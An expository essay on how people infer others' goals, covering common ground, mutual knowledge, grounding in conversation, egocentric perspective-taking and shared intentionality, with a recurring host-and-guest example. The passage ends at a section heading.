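# Common ground, shared intentionality and how people understand each other's goals

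## What has to be worked out to know what another person wants?

In psychology and philosophy, mindreading is the attribution of beliefs, desires, goals and other mental states to someone. People do it constantly and from little evidence. A host says to a guest, "Could you clear the table before they come?", and the guest starts clearing the plates, usually without asking any questions. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how she works out the right actions from those eight words, and especially about how much she relies on her own mind, including her own likes and standards.

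### What the words leave open

Suppose the table holds dirty plates, half a loaf, a third of a bottle of wine, a vase, a child's drawing and a pile of opened letters. The guest has to work out which things to move, where to put them, how carefully to handle them and what not to throw away. The host has not said who "they" are, and the guest can't tell how long she has from "before they come" unless she knows when the visitors are due. The grammar is a poor guide too, since the sentence is literally a question about what she is able to do, and a guest who said "yes" and stayed in her chair would have misunderstood it.

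The philosopher John Searle argued that all literal speech has gaps of this kind. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) goes through his examples. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes, without saying so, that the waiter will not deliver it to his house or serve it encased in concrete. "Cut" has one meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or drives a mower over the cake has disobeyed the order. There is no definite limit to the number of such background assumptions, and changing them changes what counts as obeying. Where people sell turf in strips to customers who want a lawn in a hurry, a knife might be the right tool for cutting grass. Nobody can state all the assumptions, because each added sentence depends on more of them. If the host says "take the dirty plates to the kitchen and put them by the sink", the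 guest still has to decide what counts as dirty and whether "by the sink" includes the floor.

Recanati admits that most philosophers of language hold the opposite view, that a sentence's meaning fixes the conditions under which it is true once context has settled what words like "I" and "now" refer to. Who is right makes little difference to the guest, because even if the sentence has a complete meaning, she still has to find out what to do with the bread.

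She fills the gaps partly from what she knows about dinners and partly from common ground, which is what she and the host both know and each take the other to know. But much depends on her guess about the host's goal, because the reason for the visit changes what the same eight words call for. If the visitors are coming to eat, the clean glasses can stay. If they are coming to play cards, everything has to be cleared away. If they are thinking of buying the flat, the letters should probably be put away first, and the vase can stay.

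### Goals, intentions, desires, beliefs and values

A goal is the state of affairs a person acts to bring about, in this case a clear table by eight o'clock. An intention is the plan of action the person has settled on to reach it. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), the psychologist Michael Tomasello, with Carpenter and other colleagues, takes this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman, though they keep the word "goal" for the actor's mental representation of the state and call the state itself "the desired result". They use the distinction to explain how one movement can be many different acts. Handing over an object may be giving it, lending it, returning it or getting rid of it, depending on what the person is trying to achieve. Someone who sees the guest walk out with the bread cannot tell from her walk whether she is clearing it away, fetching more or taking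 it home.

Goals also nest, so a goal can itself be a means to a larger one. The host wants the table clear to make room for the visitors, and he wants room for them so that the evening goes well. A guest who knows only that he wants the dishes in the sink will be stuck when she finds it full, but if she also knows that he wants the table clear, she can put them on the sideboard.

Sometimes the action is itself part of the goal. Tomasello and colleagues give a test for this, in which a child walks towards a closed box with her new scissors and someone opens it before she gets there. She will be pleased if she only wanted the box open, but not if she wanted to cut it open herself. The same test applies to the host. Most hosts will be content if a brother clears the table first, but a host who asked a shy guest to do it, so that the guest had something to do, will be disappointed.

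People can want things they don't intend to do. The guest may badly want to finish her wine and still intend to clear the table, because an intention involves a commitment to act that even a strong desire lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes intention as "not merely predominant desire". Desire has proved harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that philosophers dispute whether wanting a drink of water is the same state of mind as preferring mangoes to peaches or wishing never to have been born. To understand what a host wants, it is enough to know how desire differs from belief. When a belief doesn't match the world, it is mistaken and ought to change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world is merely unsatisfied, and the person who has it would like the world to change.

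Beliefs and desires produce action only in combination, so an observer has to keep track of both. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, imagine an office worker, Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park that morning and doesn't know that it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace, who knows all this, can predict that he will walk north and be disappointed. If she knew only what he wanted, she would predict that he would walk south, where the truck is. The host may also have a false belief. If he thinks the visitors are due at eight when they are coming at nine, he will be flustered by half past seven, and a guest who understands why can tell him they are coming at nine.

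A value is a lasting standard by which a person ranks outcomes. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Researchers have tested his theory of values in more than 65 countries. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular kind of action, object or situation. The order of importance matters because almost any act serves some values at the expense of others. People seldom notice this in daily life. Schwartz (2022) adds in *Understanding values* that values come to mind mainly when they conflict. A host who cares about both thrift and an attractive table may learn which matters more to him only when a guest asks whether to throw away half a pie.

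The same goal can therefore serve quite different values. Schwartz places politeness, cleanliness, helpfulness and preserving one's public image under four different values in his list of ten basic values. Any of them could be the reason for the request to clear the table. The reason affects what the host wants when something happens that the request did not cover. If wine spills on the cloth at five to eight, a host who cares about his image wants the stain hidden, while one who cares mostly about his friends' comfort may leave it and open another bottle.

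It is risky to infer people's values from particular choices, because people with different values can make the same choice. Schwartz criticises survey questions that rely on this kind of inference. A respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important aim for the country may be a tolerant person, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

### The study of mindreading

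The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) began the study of this ability under the name "theory of mind". They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed how to solve his problem. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and they took this as a sign that she attributed to the man a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it.

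The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects that the term "theory of mind" takes for granted one explanation of how people understand others. That explanation, called theory theory, is that they apply a body of mostly tacit knowledge about minds. According to its main rival, simulation theory, people run their own mental processes on the other person's situation. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of about 45 experts to clarify the vocabulary. Ninety per cent accepted a definition of "mentalizing" as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and 61 per cent treated "mindreading" as a strict synonym. The panel advised keeping "theory of mind" for the use of folk knowledge about minds, which is one of several ways of mentalizing.

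### Five things that two people can share

Having a lot "in common" can mean at least five things, and some can be true of two people without the others. So it is natural but ambiguous to say that the guest understands the host because they have a lot in common.

| What they share | At the table | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that both know | The visitors are due at eight, and the letters are unpaid bills | The guest leaves the bills on show |
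| A goal of the moment | Both want the table clear in time | She moves what the words plainly cover and then stops |
| Norms | Guests do not read a host's letters or throw away his food | She bins the leftovers he meant to keep |
| Mental machinery | Both reason, hurry and get embarrassed in much the same way | She has to learn as a bare fact that a flustered man dislikes ten questions in a row |
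| Values | Both think that visitors deserve a handsome room | Perhaps nothing, if she knows what he cares about by some other route |

A person can share some of these with the host but not others. A hired waiter has the same goal as the host for the next ten minutes and knows the norms of the job better than the host does, but may privately think the whole display absurd. An old friend with exactly the host's values can still throw out the wilted flowers if nobody has told her that they came from his daughter's wedding. A visitor from abroad may care as much as the host does about being a good guest, but stack the plates at the table, which is rude in the host's house.

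Machinery and values are especially easy to confuse. Simulation theorists often use the example of a chess player who predicts her opponent's next move by imagining what she would do in the opponent's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains that she takes on the opponent's beliefs and goals in imagination, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. For this to work, the two players must make decisions in roughly the same way. They don't need to want the same things, and in chess each wants the other to lose. So an argument that understanding requires a similar mind may be right about machinery without supporting any conclusion about values. Much of the dispute over mindreading arises because people treat the five as one and use evidence about one of them to support a claim about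 another.

### Modelling a value and holding it

Modeling someone's value means being able to predict what they care about, and a person can do this without holding the value, that is, without caring about the same thing. A good poker player may know that her opponent cannot bear to look timid, and raise when his pride will make him call, even if she has no pride of that kind herself. The same skill helps with friendlier tasks such as buying presents, so a man who finds opera unbearable can still choose the right recording for his sister.

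In a second version of the food-truck story, Grace does something similar to Harold. She wants him to find the truck without letting their colleague Luke know where it is, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south car park. Ho and colleagues point out that the trick depends on her knowing that Harold wants a free T-shirt and Luke does not. It does not depend on whether Grace wants one herself.

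Sarah's later tests hint at the same separation. Premack and Woodruff observed that she might be choosing photographs to show what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see happen to him. The man in the first videotapes was Keith, her favourite trainer. Premack and Woodruff filmed the same problems again with "Bill", for whom she had shown no affection, and offered her photographs of success and of mishap for each man. She chose success in all eight trials with Keith and in two of eight with Bill. In a further test, which roughly controlled for her liking of particular pictures, she chose a bad outcome for Bill on ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten outcomes fitted the problem he was facing. She seems to have recognised what Bill was trying to do and preferred him to fail. But the tests involved one animal and a few dozen trials, and Premack and Woodruff could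 not rule out that she simply thought Bill less competent.

Feeling what another person feels is different again. Quesque and colleagues define empathy as experiencing someone's emotional state while keeping it distinct from one's own. The guest may feel the host's nervousness without agreeing that visitors are a reason to be nervous.

A model of what another person wants does not by itself move anyone to help, as the poker player shows. But someone who does help need not share the value she is serving. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and infers that the person wants coffee. The robot should not come to want coffee itself. The paper proposes giving it one fixed objective, to get the human what the human wants, and letting it learn what that is. The person's satisfaction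 then matters to the robot in the sense that its choices aim at it. The guest may be in the same position. She may clear the table because she is fond of the host, or because that is what a guest does, even if she thinks a bare table looks like a canteen.

None of this proves that people can model values without drawing on their own. The man who hates opera may have chosen well by remembering how a favourite jazz record makes him feel and supposing that Verdi makes his sister feel something similar. He would then be using a taste he has to model one he lacks, and someone who had never loved any music might have bought the wrong thing.

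People might use their own values to understand one another's goals, or they might need only known facts, norms and a similar way of thinking. If they do use their own values, they should misread people whose values differ from theirs, and experiments ought to be able to measure by how much. Even then, it would be unclear whether a machine needs human values of its own to serve one person's intentions, or only an accurate model of that person's values.

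## How does common ground help people settle what someone means?

Suppose a host asks his guest to clear the table "before they come", expecting her to know who "they" are. If he told her about the visitors while the two of them were cooking, neither has trouble understanding the word. If she knows only because she overheard him on the telephone an hour ago, he has no idea that she heard. He therefore has no reason to think she will understand "they", and she may wonder whether he means the same people. Both of them know who is coming in either case, but this is common ground only if he told her, because then they know it together.

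The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses e-mails to illustrate the difference between having the same information and having common ground. Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. The two men now have the same information without realising it. If she had written to both at once, her visit would have been common ground, and Fred could have rung Barney to ask where they should take her for lunch.

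If people use common ground to work out most of what a speaker means, they may not need to care about the same things to understand each other.

### Lewis, Stalnaker and Clark

The idea grew out of a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two people who have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) explains that each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects him to go, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis (1969) argued that such expectations can settle into a convention. Two friends who keep meeting at the lost-and-found booth in Grand Central Station will go on meeting there, because each expects the other to turn up and to expect the same of him. Lewis thought that a language is partly a system of conventions like this. English speakers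 say "dog" and French speakers say "chien" because the people around them use that word and expect them to use it too.

Lewis also worked out what it takes for people to know something together. They need a basis for it, such as an event they all witnessed or an agreement they made. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who did much to bring the idea into the study of conversation, restates the definition in *Common ground* (Clark, 1996). A proposition *p* is common ground for the members of a community if and only if there is a basis *b* such that:

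1. every member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

Let *b* be the host's remark to the guest across the kitchen that his friends are coming at eight. Both know that he made it. Because he said it to her face, each can tell that the other knows. The remark also gives both of them reason to think that the friends are coming at eight. The overheard telephone call fails the second condition because nothing about it shows the host that she was listening.

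The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1978) applied the idea to everyday conversation. In his account, speakers presuppose whatever they take to be common ground, and each new assertion adds to it. He represents common ground as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things might be that the speakers have not ruled out. When Betty tells Barney that the afternoon will be warm enough for swimming, and he accepts this, they discard every possibility in which it is too cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves out what makes common ground common, because the set is the same whether two people ruled out the same possibilities together or separately.

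Clark extended the idea from talk to everything people do together, including playing chess and doing business. He defined two people's common ground as the sum of their mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions, which grows with each thing they do together. Once the host has told the guest to leave the glasses, he can say "and the jug" and she will know to leave that too.

### The endless "she knows that he knows"

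Clark and Marshall noticed that common ground seems to require something impossible. In their example, the Roxy cinema is showing a different Marx Brothers film every night for a week. Ann wants to ask Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", meaning *Monkey Business*. Clark and Marshall ask what she has to know before she can be confident that he will think of the right film.

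Ann has to know which film is showing, and she also has to know that Bob knows. Suppose they both read the early edition of the newspaper, which announced *A Day at the Races*, but only Ann saw the correction in the late edition. Then Bob will think of the wrong film.

Now suppose Bob has seen the late edition and circled the correction in red. Ann finds his circle, but he has no way of knowing that she has seen it. She knows that he knows about the correction, but he can still misunderstand her question, because he thinks she still expects *A Day at the Races* and will assume she is asking about that film. She therefore needs to know that Bob knows that she knows about the correction.

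Even this is not enough. Suppose Ann marked the correction in blue pencil, then watched unseen as Bob came across her mark. She now knows that he knows that she knows about the correction. But Bob does not know she was watching. As far as he can tell, Ann believes he still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he may conclude that she means that film. Clark and Marshall use a mirror to construct a fifth case, which shows that the next condition is not enough either, and the same method would produce more cases. Philosophers call the whole infinite series of conditions mutual knowledge.

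This leads to a paradox. To be sure that Bob will pick out the right film, Ann apparently has to check infinitely many conditions. Each check must take some time, however short, so she should never get round to asking her question. Yet people constantly refer to films, candles and relatives, and it takes them a few seconds at most.

Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally check just the first three or four conditions, though they concede that people may sometimes do so. This shortcut would cause few errors, since the fifth condition will hardly ever fail for someone who knows that Bob knows that she knows that he knows. But thoughts of this kind are very hard to keep straight. Clark and Marshall cite a study in which researchers asked children to describe cartoons of people thinking about each other's thoughts. No more than half of the twelve-year-olds could manage the simpler reciprocal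 cases, whereas children of six to eight already use expressions like "the dog" properly much of the time. As Clark and Marshall admit, this evidence is fairly weak, because explaining a cartoon is harder than having the thought. The number of propositions involved is a more persuasive reason for doubt. Clark (2025), in an encyclopedia article also called *Common Ground*, counts 30 separate propositions for two people who go four levels deep, and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists.

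In Clark and Marshall's solution, Ann has no reason to check the conditions one at a time if she and Bob looked at the correction together. That event would be the best evidence that Bob knows that she knows about the correction, and it would support every other condition as well.

They explain this with an example in which Ann and Bob sit on either side of a candle, and each can see the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is looking at the same time as she is, that he is paying attention, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she would draw in his place. She can then work out that he knows about the candle. Bob can likewise work out that she knows, Ann can work out that he can do this, and so on indefinitely. In practice people don't work through the series, which Lewis had already warned is a chain of implications and not a list of steps in anyone's actual reasoning.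 Ann needs only a good basis for assuming that she and Bob share this knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry questions whether endless checking was ever the real difficulty, since a person can represent an infinite series in one short sentence ("everyone believes it, at every level") without running through it. The problem it raises instead is whether anyone can have infinitely many beliefs. Lewis's account doesn't require anyone to, because it describes reasons to believe, and Ann can have a reason to believe something without having formed the belief. She may form only the first few beliefs in the series and still have good reason for the rest. This seems the best way to put it, and it fits Clark and Marshall's view of what people do in practice.

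Ann's reasoning depends on Bob's mind working like hers in one respect. She assumes that he notices and infers what she would. They need not share tastes or goals, so the candle would still be common ground if Bob hated candles or wanted to steal this one.

### Seeing, hearing and belonging

Common ground has three main bases. The strongest is physical co-presence, where two people and a thing are openly in front of one another, as with Ann, Bob and the candle. Physical co-presence can also provide a basis if Bob has not looked at the candle yet but can find it when Ann says "this candle", or if they looked at it together earlier and he can remember it.

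Another basis for common ground is linguistic co-presence. If Ann tells Bob "I bought a candle yesterday", she can then say what "the candle" cost, because she has already mentioned it. But she must also assume that Bob understood her. Clark and Marshall see this as a general trade-off, in which stronger assumptions have to make up for weaker evidence.

The third basis is membership of a community. Two people who take each other to be educated Americans can talk about George Washington without introducing him. This works only if their shared membership is mutually known. Ann may know that she and Bob both belong to Stanford University, but if Bob does not know that she belongs, he may not realise which church she means by "the church".

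The bases of common ground often combine. Ann can say "I bought a candle yesterday, but the wick had broken off", although nobody has mentioned a wick, because everyone in her community knows that candles have wicks. In a village where everyone knows about Charlie's broken leg, she can say that she saw Charlie and that "the leg is getting better".

Common ground can also narrow down what a phrase refers to when it could fit many things. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, imagine Anne talking to Pierre about "the man you met yesterday". Pierre may have met a dozen men, but he can ignore most of them because he knows that Anne has never heard of them and could not expect him to pick one of them out.

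Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) showed students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan with his budget director, David Stockman, whose face was much less familiar. They asked some of the students, "You know who this man is, don't you?" and others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" The students tended to take the first question to be about Reagan and the second to be about Stockman, though neither question described either man. The first question presupposes that the student will probably recognise the man, and the second that the student probably won't. The students could count on the questioner to know that an American student would recognise the president, so they could infer that the second question was about Stockman.

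### What strangers share and what friends share

Clark divides common ground into two types. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same cultural community, and personal common ground comes from experiences people have had together.

Ophthalmologists, New Zealanders, baseball fans and English speakers are all communities in this sense, even though their members may live far apart and not know one another. When Clark meets Ann, a New Zealander, at a party, he can assume that she knows her prime minister's name and what her country's coins look like, though he knows neither himself. He calls this knowledge of the kinds of things insiders know "outside information". If it turns out that they both love classical music, they can take for granted all the inside information of music lovers, such as who the Bachs were and what a bassoon looks like. The communities people share even affect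 their choice of words. A botanist talking to another botanist can use "fruit" to mean the ripened ovary of a plant, whether or not people eat it, but she shouldn't expect a greengrocer to understand the word that way.

People quickly work out which communities someone belongs to. In one experiment that Clark describes, a Harvard student named Kingsbury stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to a nearby department store. When he spoke with a local accent, they gave him brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, they gave him longer directions with more landmarks. In another experiment, Isaacs and Clark asked 32 pairs of people to arrange postcards of New York landmarks. One partner told the other where each card went, and nobody told them whether their partner was a New Yorker. After two postcards, they could tell 85 per cent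 of the time, largely because a New Yorker would say "Citicorp Center" where someone else would describe a tall building with a pointed top.

People are good at judging how widely known something is. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss showed Columbia University students pictures of fifteen public figures and asked how many of their fellow students would recognise each one. The students' estimates correlated at .95 with the true rates. They correctly expected nearly everyone to know Woody Allen and almost nobody to know the financier T. Boone Pickens.

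Personal common ground, unlike communal common ground, depends on a shared history. Clark compares communal common ground to an encyclopedia and personal common ground to a diary of what one has done and with whom. Even infants use what they have just been doing with an adult to work out what the adult wants. A spy might learn as much about Ann as her friend Ben knows, but this would not make the spy a friend, because Ann would be unaware of it and the two of them could not use it in conversation. Couples often develop a small private vocabulary. Clark mentions one couple who used "Let's go for a bike ride" as an invitation to smoke marijuana.

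The hired waiter from the dinner party shares plenty of communal common ground with the host but almost no personal common ground, so he cannot know that "the good plates" in this house are the chipped ones. An old friend may know this, even if she doesn't care about plates, as long as the host has told her about them and remembers telling her.

### Checking as they go

In conversation, people can check their common ground, which would be of limited use if they had to guess it correctly in advance. Clark calls this grounding, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain it with a recorded exchange between two people they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks, with some stumbling, whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She pauses and repeats, "have a car?" He says "yeah," and she answers "no." Clark and Brennan argue that until Barbara showed that she had understood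 the question, Alan had only uttered some words and had not really succeeded in asking it.

Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. When Alan asks Barbara about having a car, she may not notice that he spoke, or she may notice without hearing the words, or hear the words without understanding what he meant. By repeating "have a car?" she shows him what she had trouble with, so he has to fix only that.

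A nod or an "uh huh" can be enough evidence that a listener has understood. So can an appropriate reply, since someone who answers a question sensibly has probably understood it. Often the only evidence is continued attention. Accepting this saves people from another infinite series, in which every "uh huh" would need its own "uh huh". According to Clark and Brennan, speakers look for these positive signs rather than assuming that silence means they were understood.

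According to Clark and Brennan, speaker and listener try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How much evidence of understanding they need depends on those purposes. When one person reads out part of a book's identification number, the other repeats it and waits for a "yes" before saying thank you, which nobody does with gossip. A guest whose host tells her to put the plates in the kitchen can nod and go, but if he asks her to move his grandmother's vase, she will probably ask "on the shelf?" before she lets go of it. She needs to understand enough to put the vase in the right place, but not everything he feels about it.

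Grounding also explains how people can speak carelessly and still be understood. It is often less work for both people if the speaker starts with a rough description and lets the listener help than if the speaker takes the time to plan a perfect one. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. In one of their examples, a speaker gets stuck at "That tree has, uh, uh", his companion suggests "tentworms", and the speaker says "yeah".

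Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how such cooperation develops in eight pairs of students. The students in each pair sat at tables with a screen between them, and each had the same twelve cards. Each card showed an abstract figure made from the pieces of the Chinese tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order by talking to him. The experimenters then shuffled the cards and the pair repeated the task, for six rounds in all.

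On the first round, one director described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. On the second he asked, "the person ice skating that has two arms?" By the fourth round he had settled on "the ice skater". Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first round and 8 on the sixth. They took 3.7 turns per figure at first and about one at the end, while the matchers' requests for a fuller description fell from 36 per cent of placements to 3 per cent. The pairs got only 2 per cent of the figures wrong.

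Some of this shortening could be practice. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that people who repeatedly describe the same figure shorten their descriptions only if the listener can talk back. They also looked at word counts within each round. Fewer figures remain as the pair works through the cards, so a director who says only enough to distinguish the next figure from the rest should use fewer words towards the end of every round. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position, but in the sixth they used only 0.4 fewer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs take this to show that the pairs had settled on names and no longer adapted their descriptions to the cards that were left. That is plausible, although directors who were down to eight words had little left to cut.

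The names worked because two people had agreed to use them. Another pair might have called the same figure a ballerina. The matcher did not have to think the description was a good one, as long as she knew which figure it stood for and knew that the director knew she did.

### Starting from one's own knowledge

Work by Clark and his colleagues suggests that people are fairly good at keeping track of what others know. Boaz Keysar and his colleagues suspected that listeners don't use this knowledge when they first start to interpret a remark, but only later. Suppose a friend sits down across the desk from you and says, "Can I see this book?" One book lies between you, and your computer screen hides another from her. You know she can't mean the hidden book, but do you consider it anyway?

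Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested this with a four-by-four grid of slots holding various objects. A participant sat on one side and moved the objects as instructed by a "director" on the other side, who was secretly working for the experimenters. Some slots had a back, so only the participant could see what was in them. In one arrangement, she could see three candles, but the director could see only the two larger ones. When he asked her to move "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see, but the smallest one she could see was a candle he did not know existed.

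A camera on a headband tracked each participant's eyes. The twenty participants tended to look at the hidden candle first, on average more than half a second before they looked at the right one. They took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than when the hidden slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. In 23 per cent of the test trials they reached for the hidden object, and usually picked it up and moved it. They never reached for the irrelevant objects.

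Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment, with forty new participants, to test whether the first group had lost track of which slots the director could see into. This time, each participant helped to put the objects in the hidden slots. The result was almost the same, with participants reaching for the hidden object in 20 per cent of the test trials even though they had helped to hide it moments earlier.

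In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), each participant hid a roll of tape in a bag. The director, who did not know what was in the bag, then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. About seven in ten participants tried to move the bag at least once. They knew that the director did not know what was in it, but they did not always use that knowledge when they needed it.

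Keysar proposes that listeners use an egocentric heuristic, in which they consider whatever fits the words from their own point of view and then use common ground to correct mistakes. Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, calls the evidence for egocentric behaviour "striking", but he had also worked on an experiment that produced evidence against Keysar's explanation.

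The hidden candle was the best match for the words because it was the smallest of the three, so even a listener who took the director's view into account from the start might still glance at it. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) removed this advantage by using coloured shapes. When a speaker mentioned a red triangle, there might be two identical ones, one of which only the listener knew about. Listeners preferred the triangle that both people knew about from the earliest moments at which their eye movements could show a preference, though the secret one still attracted some looks. Common ground seems to affect where people look from early on, without ruling out other objects.

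Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016) proposed a model to reconcile these results. In it, a listener estimates how likely the speaker is to mean each object, once assuming that only shared objects count and once assuming that everything she can see counts. She then takes a weighted average of the two estimates. If only the shared candles count, "the small candle" means the middle-sized one, but if they all count, it means the smallest. A listener who gave the shared view a weight of 0.7 and her own view 0.3 would favour the right candle by 0.7 to 0.3, but would still be tempted by the wrong one. With two identical triangles, the shared one is a candidate in both views and the secret one only in her own, so she should strongly favour the shared triangle. The same listener, using the same weights, could therefore look egocentric in one experiment and considerate in another.

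In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed instead that people start from their own perspective and adjust step by step until they reach an answer that seems plausible. They stop too early because the first plausible answer is usually still too close to where they began. This predicts that people should be more egocentric when they are in a hurry and less so when someone pays them to be accurate, and the experiments found both effects. The weighing model can accommodate these results if haste changes the weights. The early preference for the shared triangle is harder to explain if people always begin with their own view alone. Both accounts allow that people can take another's view, and in Keysar's own experiments they left the hidden object alone about four times out of five.

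The same tendency appears when people estimate what others know. About half of the Columbia students could name General Alexander Haig from a photograph, and those who could thought him much more recognisable than the others did. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists and economists call the curse of knowledge. This is consistent with the correlation of .95, which measures whether the students put the public figures in the right order. They could do that even if each of them overrated the fame of the faces they recognised.

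Clark thinks it is sensible to start from one's own knowledge when judging what others know. An American who knows how many senators there are has some evidence, though only from one person, that other Americans know it too. The method works well within a community but badly outside it, so it helps to find out early that Ann is from New Zealand. These experiments all concern knowledge. Whether people project their preferences in the same way is a separate question that bears more directly on shared values.

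### How values get into common ground

People in these examples mostly use facts and conventions. They need to know which candle the other can see, what is on at the Roxy and what "fruit" means to a botanist. Clark also includes values, which he lists among the things that ophthalmologists can take for granted in one another, along with their beliefs, jargon and skills, and among the things that members of a political party share.

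By his own definition, however, common ground always consists of propositions that people have information about. A value enters it as a belief about who cares about what. For example, a guest may disagree that visitors deserve a handsome room, but it can still be common ground between her and her host that he thinks they do, if he has said so often enough in her presence. She needs that belief about him to decide what to do about the stain on the cloth. Similarly, an atheist who has a Baptist minister to dinner can take it as common ground that the minister will want to say grace, and will wait to eat until he has finished.

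People can even proceed as if they held a value that they don't. Stalnaker came to define common ground through acceptance, which is broader than belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, and people do this with assumptions they privately doubt. A speechwriter and the politician she works for can discuss how best to defend lower taxes without asking whether taxes should be lower, even if she thinks they shouldn't be.

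An outsider has limited knowledge of a community. She may know that the minister cares about grace without knowing whether a joke about it would amuse him. Insiders are more likely to know such details, and since people often join communities whose values they share, those who share a value tend to know more about it. This advantage comes from their knowledge rather than from holding the value, so a lapsed Baptist would have it too. Beliefs about what "people like us" care about are also generalisations, and may be wrong about the particular person at the table. To learn what that person cares about, the guest needs personal common ground or has to ask.

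Clark raises a more serious difficulty, which is that some inside information is ineffable. Skiers know the feel of cold wind and deep snow, and he thinks others cannot understand such experiences without having had them. He says the same of how it feels to be a born-again Christian. He offers no experiment to support this, and it is unclear how much it matters in practice, since the atheist can put down her fork without knowing what prayer is like. But if caring deeply about something is an experience of this kind, a person who has never done so may find it harder to predict what the minister will want in a situation new to them both.

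## What does sharing a goal add to understanding one?

A guest and her host are carrying a table to the window. He stops in the doorway and nods at a vase on a stool beside her, and she moves it out of the way. She understands the nod because she knows what they are doing together, while someone watching from the sofa might think he was admiring the vase.

In 2005 Tomasello and colleagues argued that acting together in this way most distinguishes people from other apes. In their view, apes can tell what others are trying to do, but only humans also form joint goals and want to share their experiences. They call this shared intentionality. It covers several things that could exist separately: working out someone's goal, having a joint goal in which each person has a part, attending to something together, and wanting to share all this. If cooperation helps people understand each other, it matters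 how much partners must already have in common, and whether that includes their values.

### Working out a goal

Apes seem to be fairly good at telling what someone is trying to do. In one experiment that Tomasello and colleagues describe, an adult passed toys to infants across a table, but sometimes he teased them by holding one back or couldn't get it out of its container. Infants of nine months and older were more impatient when he was unwilling than when he was unable, but six-month-olds made no such distinction. Chimpanzees behaved much like the older infants when a human passed them food through a hole in a plastic wall. They gestured more and left sooner if he refused to give it to them, but tended to wait if he was fumbling. They got no food either way, so they were probably responding to what he was trying to do.

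Chimpanzees also use this ability against each other. When a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food, she tends to go for the pieces that the dominant one can't see. Some psychologists, including Daniel Povinelli, think that apes learn only how others behave and don't understand their goals. Tomasello once held a similar view but changed his mind because of experiments like these.

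### Having a goal together

Two people can have the same goal, and know that they do, without having a joint goal. Tomasello and colleagues imagine two people who each want a box open and know that the other does too. They may still race to open it first. To have a joint goal, each must want the two of them to open it together, and must want the other to want this too. For example, someone who invites a friend to the cinema would be disappointed to learn that she came only because her mother made her.

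Partners also need to coordinate their actions. One may hold the box steady while the other cuts it open, and each has to understand both jobs well enough to help the other or swap roles. Tomasello and colleagues call the resulting plan a joint intention.

Philosophers disagree about what a joint intention is. Michael Bratman defines it in terms of individual intentions. The guest and the host each intend that they move the table together, both know this, and they adjust their plans to each other. Margaret Gilbert thinks they have made a joint commitment, which gives them obligations to each other. If the guest puts down her end and walks off, the host has a right to complain. John Searle thinks each of them has a "we-intention", a basic state of mind that can't be reduced to a set of individual intentions. Tomasello and colleagues take most of their definition from Bratman but add Gilbert's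 idea of commitment. The choice of definition affects what an experimenter should look for, since partners might coordinate their plans very well and still feel no obligation to each other.

### Attending together and wanting to share

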